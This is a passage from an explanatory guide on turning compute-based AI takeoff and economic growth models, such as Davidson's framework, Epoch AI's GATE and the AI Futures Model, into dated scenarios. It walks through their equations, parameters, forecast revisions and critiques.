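# Writing AI scenarios from compute-based takeoff and economic growth models

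## What takeoff and growth models are, and how a story is made from one

An AI takeoff model is a computer simulation of how quickly AI improves as it approaches and then passes human ability. An economic growth model traces how an economy's output rises as capital, labour and ideas accumulate. Since 2023 several researchers have combined the two, reasoning that AI progress depends on money and that the money available may come to depend on AI. The simulation produces curves, and some writers use curves like these to write a story that gives dates to events in the coming years. They call the story a scenario.

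### What goes in and what comes out

The user of such a model has to make assumptions about how fast spending on AI will rise, how fast chips and algorithms will improve, and how capable an AI must be before it can take over a given share of human tasks. The user enters each assumption as one or more numbers, called parameters, before the simulation starts. The model then produces curves, with values for every year or for shorter intervals, that typically show the size of the largest training run, the efficiency of algorithms, the share of tasks AI could do, and gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

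One set of parameter values gives one run, or trajectory, which is the path of all the variables through time. Since nobody knows the right values, modellers often draw them at random thousands of times and simulate each draw. They call this a Monte Carlo analysis and the full set of runs an ensemble.

The central quantity in most of these models is effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Researchers measure training computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and differences between systems in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. To illustrate algorithmic efficiency, Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gives the example of one FLOP with 2025 software doing the work of ten with 2020 software. Using a single scale is convenient but probably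 too simple. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) states that it lumps together improvements that make existing abilities cheaper and breakthroughs that open up new ones, and that it ignores the supply of training data.

Davidson counts a task as one AI could "readily automate" if organisations could profitably hand it over to AI within a year of making that a priority, and if there is enough computing power to run the copies. A task can meet this definition before any organisation has automated it. A curve at 60% therefore shows the share of tasks that AI could readily automate. A writer who turns this into 60% of office workers being out of work is adding something the curve doesn't show.

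### The feedback loop

In these models, more capable AI can do more tasks, which helps to produce still more capable AI. Davidson's slides for a talk, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe three ways this happens. First, automation raises output, and a richer economy invests more in chips and training. Second, AI does part of the chip designers' work, which makes computation cheaper, so the same budget buys a bigger training run. Third, AI does part of the work of improving training algorithms, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model. The third can be the fastest, because better algorithms don't require new factories.

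The loop doesn't necessarily accelerate. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest. A hundred million AI programmers might spend most of their time waiting for an experiment to finish or a chip plant to open. Modellers usually represent this bottleneck with the substitution parameter (rho), which sets how strongly the tasks not yet automated limit total output. The two sides of this old argument can then debate the value of rho, though defining the parameter doesn't establish which side is right.

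### Where the models came from

Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made early forecasts by comparing the human brain's operations per second with the growth in computing power. In 1988 Moravec expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a human professional) in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. This history comes from *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

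Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, asked instead how much computation it would take to *train* something like a brain. Her target was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Most people call the report Bio Anchors. Davidson's post introducing his own work, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, reduces its core to three factors:

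- a probability distribution over the FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms, including some chance that no amount would be enough;
- steady algorithmic progress, which lowers that requirement every year;
- steady growth in the largest training run, as chips improve and budgets rise.

Transformative AI becomes possible when the rising line meets the falling one. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the report's median requirement at 10³⁵ FLOP, against about 10²⁴ for the largest training runs of 2022, a gap of eleven OOMs. If compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every 2.5 years, the rates Davidson attributes to Bio Anchors, together they would cover about 0.24 OOMs a year and take some 46 years to close the gap. Growing budgets shorten that time, and the median date came out at about 2050 (Davidson gives 2053, Alexander 2052). The uncertainty is huge,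 and much of it comes from not knowing whether an AI can learn from tasks that take seconds or needs tasks that take months. That difference alone changes the training compute required by about five OOMs.

Bio Anchors assumes that AI progress continues at a steady rate, whatever the AI systems of the time can do. A story based on it alone would therefore have an ending but few events leading up to it.

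Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (FTM), which the research group Epoch AI coded, covers the period before AGI. In the model, progress in chips and algorithms depends on research effort, and AI supplies a growing part of that effort. To estimate when partial automation arrives, Davidson uses the effective FLOP gap, which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. The takeoff duration is the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of those tasks to AI that could readily automate 100%. With the same distribution of training requirements as Bio Anchors, Davidson got a median AGI date of 2043, ten years earlier than Bio Anchors did. This was partly because AI sped up research in his model, and partly because he expected more spending and allowed extra computation at run time to substitute for training.

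In Davidson's model, investment grows at one rate until the world "wakes up" to AI, then at a faster one. He called these assumptions "hacky". In 2025 Epoch AI replaced that rule in its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) with an imaginary planner who chooses how much to invest to maximise the value of consumption over time.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a narrower model, the AI Futures Model. It focuses on AI automating the software side of AI research, first coding and then "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The group estimated the effective compute needed to fully automate coding by extrapolating the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, rather than using the brain as an anchor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks that length.

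### Projections and forecasts

A model run is a conditional projection of what would happen under a given set of equations and parameter values. A forecast is what somebody believes will happen, with the model as one piece of evidence among several. People often confuse the two, and modellers have tried to prevent this. In the documentation for GATE, Epoch AI calls the outputs "conditional forecasts", says they are not its own predictions, and trusts their general shape far more than their numbers. This caution is understandable. According to Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025), the simulated world under the default settings immediately puts 20% of its output into AI development, which the real world plainly hasn't done.

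Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project adjusted the results of the December 2025 model when making his own forecasts. With his parameters, the model gave a median date of late 2030, but he forecast mid-2032 to allow for data shortages and undiscovered mistakes in the model. He also adjusted toward a faster takeoff, raising the chance of going from full coding automation to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model omits the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

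Forecasts also depend on conditions, and they go out of date quickly. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected a more advanced milestone, AI that makes all human AI researchers obsolete, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical pace, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Outsiders can't check that estimate properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to internal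 data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles much shorter pieces of real work than the forecast curves imply. A scenario writer can't settle this dispute, but can at least record which version of the model and which month's settings the story uses.

### From curves to a story

Growth curves leave out most of what people want to know. Davidson's framework can be used to estimate the year in which AI could add $10 trillion to annual output, but not when AI will become superhuman at deception or how a government would respond. Alexander imagines that after the upheaval, Davidson could claim only this much: "We drew a curve whose shape sort of corresponds to this process."

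Writing a story also forces the writer to make specific claims. In *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this kind, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) complained that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. They accepted that this meant depicting one of many possible futures. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. Writing a story from a simulation takes six steps.

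1. **Choose a model.** This decides which variables the story can draw on. The FTM and GATE both contain a world economy; the AI Futures Model has research milestones but does not model automation across the general economy.
2. **Set the parameters.** There are many. Alexander counts sixteen main ones and fifty others in the FTM, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* puts GATE's at over forty. A single one can carry the plot: in the AI Futures Model, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), one setting could move full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.
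3. **Choose a run.** An ensemble may hold 10,000 of them, and a story follows one or a few.
4. **Turn variables into events.** The year in which a curve crosses 20% has to become something that happens to somebody.
5. **Add what the model lacks.** Rivalry, law, public anger and alignment failure (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) mostly belong here. In Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Imposed on a run, a decision like that is an exogenous shock, a change that the model's own equations do not produce.
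6. **Label what came from where.** Readers need to know which statements would change if someone moved a parameter, and which would change only if the author had a different opinion about politics. They also need to know the purpose, since *AI 2027* aimed at prediction and *AI 2040* is a recommendation.

In practice, a writer repeats the middle steps, because an event in step 5, such as a ban on large training runs, can make the curves from step 3 impossible.

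### An example: Alexander's retelling of Davidson

In a 2023 post, Alexander explains Davidson's model to general readers and ends by turning it into a very short story. He keeps Davidson's parameters and follows what he calls the "mainline world". He describes this as an average of simulations, so it may not match any single run of the model. In the story, the largest training run grows about tenfold a year for a while. Around 2040, AI takes over much of the research, and more progress happens in two years than in decades at the usual pace.

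The story's millions of AI workers, who appear almost overnight, come from a calculation of Davidson's that Alexander quotes. Suppose a developer trains AGI with 10³² FLOP over four months. That takes hardware running at about 10²⁵ FLOP per second. If a tenth of that, 10²⁴, runs the finished system and each copy needs 10¹⁶, the developer can run 100 million copies. Davidson guesses that by then, doubling the quality of AI software will take 4 million researcher-years. A hundred million researchers would finish that work in about two weeks if they never got in one another's way. Davidson gives a rounder figure of a month.

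Other parts of the closing passage have weaker roots in the model, or none.

| Alexander's story | What Davidson's model supplies | What Alexander adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do an appreciable share of human tasks | The 20% milestone, with a date | A vaguer date: the next few years or decades |
| Millions of copies are available almost at once | The ratio between training and running costs | Prompt release by the developer, a condition he states in a note |
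| Employers fire a substantial part of the workforce | Nothing | The dismissals |
| Technology advances orders of magnitude faster | Faster progress in AI software and chips | The extension to all other technology |
| AIs handle every part of the economy within months, or years at most | AI that *could* do all cognitive work, about three years after the 20% milestone | Adoption by everyone |

The dismissals do not fit Davidson's model, which assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks without delay, so mass unemployment cannot occur in any of his runs. Alexander's guess about the real world may still be sensible, arguably more so than Davidson's assumption. The last row also departs from Davidson's own forecast. He expects that if AI is aligned, it will take about ten years to go from actual use in 20% of economic tasks to actual use in more than 95%, because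 new technologies spread slowly, threatened workers and organisations resist, and people will hesitate to hand over decisions.

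## Producing a run with Epoch AI's GATE model

GATE runs on a web page. The user sets the parameters, waits for a solver to finish, and gets yearly curves from 2025 onwards, which can be exported or compared with another run. The model has three groups of equations, which Epoch AI calls modules. The first turns money into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and the third turns tasks into GWP, part of which goes back into the first. A writer doesn't have to solve the equations, but it helps to know which one causes a bend in a curve.

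The equations here are slightly simplified from the technical paper, *GATE*. The default values come from Epoch AI's documentation because the paper's text and tables give different values for a few of them.

### From money to effective compute

Spending on AI goes to three things: chips, research on better chips, and research on better software. Both kinds of research follow the same rule. For hardware, let H be the number of operations that a dollar's worth of chips performs in a year, and R the yearly research budget. Then:

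growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ × Λ

The constant θ is set so that the equation matches the growth rates at the start of the run, 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software. The exponent λ gives extra spending diminishing returns, partly because researchers get in one another's way. At the default of 0.14, doubling the budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. The exponent φ makes further gains harder as H rises.

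Over long periods the ratio λ/φ matters most, because it sets how many doublings of efficiency each doubling of research spending can support. Epoch AI uses 5.2 for hardware, which Davidson estimated from graphics chips made between 2006 and 2022. For software it uses 1.25, based on fields such as computer chess and image recognition.

The last term, Λ, represents the physical ceiling:

Λ = (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_start)

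It starts at 1 and falls to 0 as H approaches its maximum. By default, hardware has five OOMs of room and software has four. Once hardware has used half of its five OOMs, the same research effort yields half the growth it would without a ceiling. The software ceiling is close to a guess, and Epoch AI considers anything from a hundredfold to a trillionfold improvement plausible.

In GATE, about 30% of the chip stock wears out each year, and new chips cost more per unit the faster the stock expands. If x is the capacity added in a year as a share of existing capacity, then at the default settings each unit costs ((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / (8x) times the normal price. Adding 10% raises the cost per unit by about a third, and adding 100% raises it to ten times the normal price. Heat limits the world's total computing to 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, a figure Epoch AI worked out by allowing computers 1% of the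 energy that the Earth gives off.

A software advance raises effective compute immediately because it applies to every chip already installed, while a hardware advance raises it only as chips with the new design are bought.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

GATE orders all economically useful tasks, including physical ones, by how much compute AI needs to do them. It has no named tasks, so a writer who wants paralegals to be automated before plumbers has to supply that order.

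The share of tasks AI can do, f, depends on the effective compute in the largest training run, C:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C_start) / (log C_full − log C_start)

The share of tasks automated stays at f₀, about 10%, below C_start and at 100% above C_full. Between the two, it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Full automation takes 10^36.5 FLOP by default, a central estimate from Cotra's report. The "FLOP gap fraction" is the fraction of the distance in OOMs between the largest training run of early 2025 and full automation over which the share rises. Its default of 55% spreads the rise over about six OOMs, so each extra OOM in that range automates roughly another 15% of all tasks. This gap differs slightly from Davidson's effective FLOP gap, which concerns only cognitive tasks.

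C also includes a bonus for letting a model compute for longer when it is used. Every two OOMs of extra running compute can replace one OOM of training compute, up to five OOMs of running compute, so the bonus is worth at most 2.5 OOMs of training compute. With these defaults, the climb begins when the largest training run reaches about 10²⁸ effective FLOP, a little over 200 times its starting size.

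In GATE, automating a task takes enough training for AI to do it and enough computing power to run the copies. The number of "digital workers" on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount needed to produce one worker's output. That amount rises from 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10²⁴ for the hardest. GATE starts with 10²⁸ FLOP a year for running AI, enough for ten trillion workers on the easiest task, or ten thousand on the hardest if AI could do it yet. An AI whose training falls one order of magnitude short of what a task needs can still do the task, but running it takes a hundred times as much computing power.

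In Epoch AI's experience, the training requirement, the FLOP gap fraction and the two research ratios are among the settings that change results most, so they are the obvious ones to vary first.

### From tasks to output

The third module first combines the work done on all tasks into one quantity, effective labour:

effective labour = (average of nᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here nᵢ is the number of human and digital workers on task i. GATE requires ρ to be negative, so that tasks complement one another and a shortage of work on some of them limits the total. The default of −0.65 is the midpoint of a range of estimates for the economy as a whole rather than for pairs of tasks. Output then follows a standard formula:

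GWP = A × (effective labour)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35

Users can add a factor in fixed supply, such as land, which is off by default. A stands for general productivity, which GATE keeps constant. In a GATE run, AI adds workers and improves chips and AI software, but makes no discoveries that raise productivity elsewhere. This matters for a story because none of the growth comes from new drugs or materials. Epoch AI left such discoveries out because they would often lead to unbounded growth, which its method can't handle, and it accepts that the omission may make the results too conservative.

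### The planner

GATE has no companies, wages or prices. The planner decides everything for the world, and the value it maximises is:

sum over time of e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

In this formula, c is consumption per person, g is population growth, and β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, 5% a year. The parameter η, 1.45 by default, makes an extra dollar worth less to a richer person. A higher η makes the planner less willing to cut consumption now for the benefit of wealthier people later.

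Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides computing power between training and running AI, which makes five free choices a year. The solver typically covers 160 years to report 80, so it has to find 800 numbers. It starts with a guess, calculates the total value of consumption, and adjusts all the numbers to raise the total. It repeats this until the improvement becomes negligible or it runs out of attempts.

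The planner also knows the automation curve in advance. In a default run, it knows from the first year that AI will eventually do every task and how much compute that will take, so it will pay for chips and research in 2025 that only become worthwhile years later.

Epoch AI warns that optimisation errors make GATE's results unreliable for some parameter values. The technical paper's appendix still contains an editor's note about whether anything stops the solver from settling on a local optimum. An odd kink in a curve may therefore be a solver error, so it is worth changing a parameter slightly and rerunning the model before writing the kink into a scenario as a recession.

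### How much 30% automation can add

Suppose AI can do 30% of tasks, and computing power is so plentiful that there is no limit to how much of that work gets done. Start with one unit of labour on every task, so that effective labour is 1. Because ρ is negative, an unlimited quantity raised to the power ρ is zero, and the automated tasks drop out of the sum. Their former workers move to the other 70%, each of which now gets 1/0.7, or 1.43 units. Effective labour becomes:

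(0.7 × 1.43^(−0.65))^(1/−0.65) ≈ 2.5

With capital fixed, unlimited free labour on nearly a third of all tasks raises output to 2.5^0.65, or about 1.8, times its old level. The same calculation gives the upper limit on output for any other share of tasks.

| Share of tasks automated without limit | Effective labour, workers move | Output, workers move | Output, workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|
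| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 3.1 times | 2 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 7.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 350 times | 45 times | 10 times |

The output figures hold capital constant and start from an economy with no automation. GATE starts with about 10% of tasks already automated, so the gain from reaching 30% is smaller, perhaps as little as 1.5-fold.

These are changes in the level of output. Output rises once from 1 to 1.8, then stays there unless something else changes. The growth rate depends on how long the rise takes. It is about 22% a year over three years, 6% over ten, and 3% over twenty, which would be hard to tell from an ordinary economy.

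Two things in a GATE run keep growth going for longer. First, a richer economy builds more capital, and if capital eventually grows in proportion to output, the 1.8-fold gain would become 2.5-fold. Second, the share of automated tasks keeps rising, which raises the ceiling set by human labour faster and faster, and removes it if the share reaches 100%.

### What the default run shows

Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both helped build the model, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that with default settings, growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Explosive growth, above 30% a year, requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. They had expected bottlenecks to slow growth more than this, but found that even a much more negative ρ usually failed to prevent a large acceleration within the first five years.

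By default the model gives growth of 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this "far too aggressive to be plausible" and the figure itself extremely unlikely to prove correct. Epoch AI has built three optional add-ons that slow things down:

- **Research wedge.** AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so the planner invests as if research were less productive.
- **Investor uncertainty.** The planner no longer knows how far automation can go. In Potlogea and Ho's version it begins with a 50% chance that AI will stall at 30% of tasks, and drops that idea once AI gets past 30%.
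- **No reallocation.** People whose tasks AI takes over don't move to other tasks, as in the last column of the table above.

With all three add-ons on, when AI has automated 40% of tasks, growth is 12% a year, about the fastest rate East Asian economies reached in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation. The third add-on is more restrictive than reality, since some people do change jobs, but none of the add-ons prevents full automation, because the user has set the model to reach it. The uncertainty add-on changes only what the planner believes. To model a world in which AI permanently stalls at, say, 80% of tasks, the user has to exclude full automation from the possibilities.

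The finding about 30% automation also depends on the planner more than it appears to. As the worked example shows, 30% automation produces growth of 20% a year only if the economy reaches that level quickly, and in GATE it does so because the planner spends so heavily.

### Comparison with 2025 and 2026

According to Potlogea and Ho, the best level of AI investment for 2025 in the default run is $25 trillion, or 24% of GWP. They explain that the world pays its workers roughly $50 trillion a year, so if AI could eventually do all that work, bringing full automation forward even slightly would be worth an enormous sum.

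Actual spending has been far lower. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put the four companies' combined capital spending for 2025 at about $410 billion, roughly a sixtieth of the planner's figure. That total includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out many other companies, but no reasonable correction would close the gap. Growth also looks ordinary. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to grow by 3.2% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026, so reaching 23% in 2027 would mean growing about seven times as fast as the year before.

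Potlogea and Ho tried to lower the investment figure. The research wedge alone barely changed it, but adding investor uncertainty brought it down to around 15% of GWP, which is still some $16 trillion. They suggest other reasons why actual investment is lower, including fear of regulation or taxes, doubts about robotics, and the possibility that investors can see something wrong with GATE. They can't identify the main cause, but they treat the result as at least some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI development might do.

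The evidence seems weak, because a planner who is certain of full automation and receives all of its benefits has very different reasons to invest from a company that is sure of neither. The result shows how valuable full automation would be if it were guaranteed, but it is little help in judging whether anyone in 2025 should have been confident enough to pay for it. According to Epoch AI's documentation, investment near the start of a run can be quite different from today's because the solver looks for the best allocation rather than the actual one.

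For a scenario, this makes the dates the least trustworthy part of a run. Epoch AI recommends GATE for qualitative dynamics. A writer can take from it that growth accelerates well before AI can do everything and that investment rises ahead of the benefits, then choose the years on other grounds. Epoch AI also expects GATE to make poor predictions from about the point where everything is automated. The planner then stops training AI entirely, because the model has no tasks beyond those humans can do.

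### Reviews and objections

Epoch AI's site has reviews of the paper by two people who wanted quite different things from it. One of them, the economist Ben Golub, wrote that the paper should definitely be published. He praised its treatment of limits and of the difference between software, which improves all existing chips, and hardware, which doesn't. His main worry was that ρ never changes. An AI that begins by doing routine work for experienced staff may end up supervising or replacing them, and a fixed ρ can't represent that shift. He thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might be fragile if ρ could vary, which is awkward because Epoch AI recommends the model for those predictions. He also questioned the assumption behind the research wedge. AI research may spread benefits that its developers don't capture, but it also creates risks that fall on others, so it isn't obvious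 that the world does too little of it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who spent about three hours on the paper, thought GATE's takeoff was far too slow. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he says it represents how AI earns money that pays for more chip factories better than earlier models did. But he objects to its "fatal assumptions", which in his view amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. Such AI might speed up research or build chip factories in ways nobody has tried. Epoch AI's 95th-percentile preset gave him a takeoff much less aggressive than his own median, and he doubted that any setting would reproduce his views. He is probably right, since Potlogea and Ho say that GATE can't produce a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software, unless the whole economy also grows at rates such as 1,000% a year.

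In a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin both put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Fradkin said AI couldn't speed up housing, clinical trials or politics in two years. Benzell answered that growth this fast would hit other limits long before clinical trials mattered, because even people mining ore by hand would have to become about a quarter more productive in a year.

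Their criticism of the equations is more useful to a scenario writer. GATE assumes that every pair of tasks is equally substitutable, so it treats trimming a hedge and driving a bus the same way as washing hair and cutting it. Benzell also found the shape of the automation curve arbitrary ("They just like sigmoids"), though the curve is actually a straight line with flat ends. When Fradkin lowered the FLOP gap fraction from 55% to 40%, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028, which bothered him because nobody knows the right value. When Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings the web page allowed, growth still reached 10% in 2030. He thought a model should at least allow for a world with no takeoff.

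Benzell was too harsh in saying he had no idea why 10% of tasks start out automated, because the documentation explains it. Epoch AI chose the figure so that spending on running AI at the start of the simulation matches its real share of GWP. The figure doesn't measure how much work AI does today, and a story shouldn't use it that way.

Potlogea and Ho's post, published after the episode, addresses many of these complaints, though it doesn't mention the podcast. They accept that GATE leaves out robotics, imperfect competition and the slow spread of new technology. But they worry that adding one bottleneck after another would eventually make the model produce whatever result its critics expect. They also point out that some people find GATE too fast and others too slow, and take this as a reason to avoid near-certainty either way, such as putting the chance of explosive growth this century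 below 1% or above 99%.

The modest conclusion is reasonable, but criticism from both sides doesn't show that the default run is close to correct. Greenblatt's objection is mostly about what AI can do for research, while Benzell and Fradkin's is mostly about how quickly an economy can use it, and both could be right. In that case, AI would improve faster than in GATE while GWP grew more slowly. That combination is very hard to produce by changing GATE's settings, because the model has a single chain from compute to tasks to output.

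## Producing a run with models of automated AI research

Models of automated AI research leave out the world economy and follow a single leading AI company. Since they don't calculate GWP, a writer can pair very fast AI progress with a slow economy, which is hard to do in GATE. The AI Futures Model is the most detailed of these models, and it also runs on a web page. It produces dates for a series of milestones and curves showing how much AI speeds up the company's research.

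The modellers decide in advance how the company's computing power and human staff will grow. They also fix how the company divides its computing power among training, experiments and running AI coders. The model then goes round a loop:

1. Human and AI coders together supply coding labour.
2. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company gets through.
3. The number of experiments, multiplied by research taste, gives research effort.
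4. Research effort makes software more efficient, though each gain is harder to get than the last.
5. More efficient software raises effective compute, which improves the AI's coding and taste.

The same equations apply throughout a run. The three stages differ in which part of the loop matters most.

### Automating coding

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC). A company with an AC would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

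In the model, the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. By default the curve levels off at 105% so that AI can eventually do every coding task. If it levelled off at exactly 100%, the share would approach 100% without reaching it, and people would always keep a few coding tasks.

Those last tasks matter a lot because rho is −2 here, compared with −0.65 in GATE. If AI does unlimited work on 90% of coding tasks and all the human coders move to the other 10%, coding labour rises 32-fold, whereas it would rise 350-fold with GATE's rho. Adding coders in parallel also has diminishing returns, so doubling coding labour increases its contribution by only about 40%.

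The model still needs an estimate of how much effective compute an AC takes, which the original version based on METR's time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, here 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The modellers estimate how horizons have grown with effective compute and extend the trend. The user chooses the horizon at which an AI would count as an AC, and the model calculates the effective compute at which the trend reaches it.

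For example, suppose the horizon is one hour and doubles every four months. Reaching one working year, about 2,000 hours, takes 11 doublings, or 44 months. Requiring three working years adds only about six months, but a doubling time of 5.5 months instead of four would add more than a year to the original 44 months.

The shape of the trend matters even more. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the AI Futures Project expects each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last. According to METR, changing the model's setting for this could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo assumed in December 2025 that doublings never get easier, his AC date moved from 2029 to 2034. He also worried that METR would more or less have to give up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to create and to pay people to complete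 for timing.

### Automating research taste

Once AI does the coding, progress depends increasingly on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The December version assumed that a top researcher, roughly one in a thousand, gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. As effective compute grows, AI moves up this scale and replaces the researchers it surpasses. The company's average taste rises slowly while AI is replacing its weakest researchers, then much faster once AI is better than nearly all of them.

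This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes all human AI researchers obsolete. Beyond that point, the model extends the human scale up to a limit. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste. A survey of twelve people gives the scale some support within the human range, but no human researcher is nine standard deviations above the median, so the scale can't be checked against people at that level.

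### The feedback loop after full automation

In the third stage AI improves itself with no human researchers involved. Two of its milestones concern general ability:

- **Top-Human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI)** is further ahead of the best humans than they are of the median professional, by a factor of two, again in nearly every kind of cognitive work.

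The model estimates the AI's abilities in other fields very roughly from its ability at AI research, so the run gives less support for a scene in which AI outperforms every lawyer than for one in which it outperforms every programmer.

How fast this stage goes depends mainly on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median settings in December, taste improved more slowly, so if nothing else were improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his simulations, though, the doublings got faster. A run can still reach ASI without this acceleration, because the company keeps adding computing power.

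METR counts 33 parameters in the model, and the web page has main sliders for the five that change the results most. The date of the AC depends especially on how fast horizons are doubling now, whether doublings get easier, and what horizon an AC needs. The time from AC to ASI is most sensitive to how much taste AI gains as effective compute grows.

### Results from December 2025 to the latest updates

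In December, Kokotajlo's settings gave a median AC date of 2029, about a year earlier than Lifland's. His own forecast was 2030; like Lifland, he chose a later date than the model's. With Lifland's settings, 26% of runs went from AC to ASI in less than a year, but the median run took about five years.

These dates were three to five years later than those from the model behind *AI 2027*, mostly because of better modelling rather than new evidence. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had exaggerated how much early AI would help. The new model also included the computing power needed for experiments, which made the dates about a year later.

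The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update moved Kokotajlo's AC median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, and brought TED-AI forward by about a year and a half. Both had previously used a horizon doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo now shortened to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he required for an AC from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

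By August the AI Futures Project had added two other ways to locate the AC, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to one, or whether any finite horizon does. One uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its simplest form, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

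Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an AC at 20. With these values, the formula puts the AC 21 months away, in about May 2028. His rough lower bound for current uplift was 1.04, from a METR study that METR thinks is biased downward. Using 1.04 instead delays the AC by only about two years, to about April 2030, even though the two estimates of current uplift are far apart.

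The doubling time is a bigger problem, since making it twice as long doubles the wait. Kokotajlo's estimate relies partly on surveys of Anthropic employees, who reported an uplift of 1.25 and then, seven months later, 4. They may well be overestimating. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's figures for merged code to estimate that coding agents alone more than double the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, but others at METR disagree with him.

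All three methods gave similar AC dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the settings for all three methods, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own settings. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unknowingly leaned towards confirming their existing views.

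In August, the model also began to include the time it takes to retrain an AI with better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasts since then also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a writer can add a government pause to one of these newer runs without counting the same delay twice.

The forecasters still disagree. Brendan Halstead, who joined them for this update, thought the model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030, and lowered it to 60%. In the comments on the August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader noted that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away and that Lifland's median was no closer to Kokotajlo's than before. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The November update moved the dates earlier again, with an SAR in 2027.

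A simpler model, published by METR in February, suggests that the overall picture doesn't depend on all this detail. It has eight parameters, omits time horizons and research taste, and never reaches full automation. If AI does a share f of the research almost instantly, only the human part takes time, so the work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. At 50% automation it goes twice as fast, and at 99% it goes 100 times as fast. The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032, and by 2035 most runs have 300 to 3,000 times the research output. Kwa, who built the model in about 15 hours, calls the parameter values educated guesses. He also based it on the AI Futures Model, so the two could easily share mistakes.

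### The condition for a software intelligence explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress keeps accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. If AI already does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But the next improvement takes more research, because the easy ideas have already been used.

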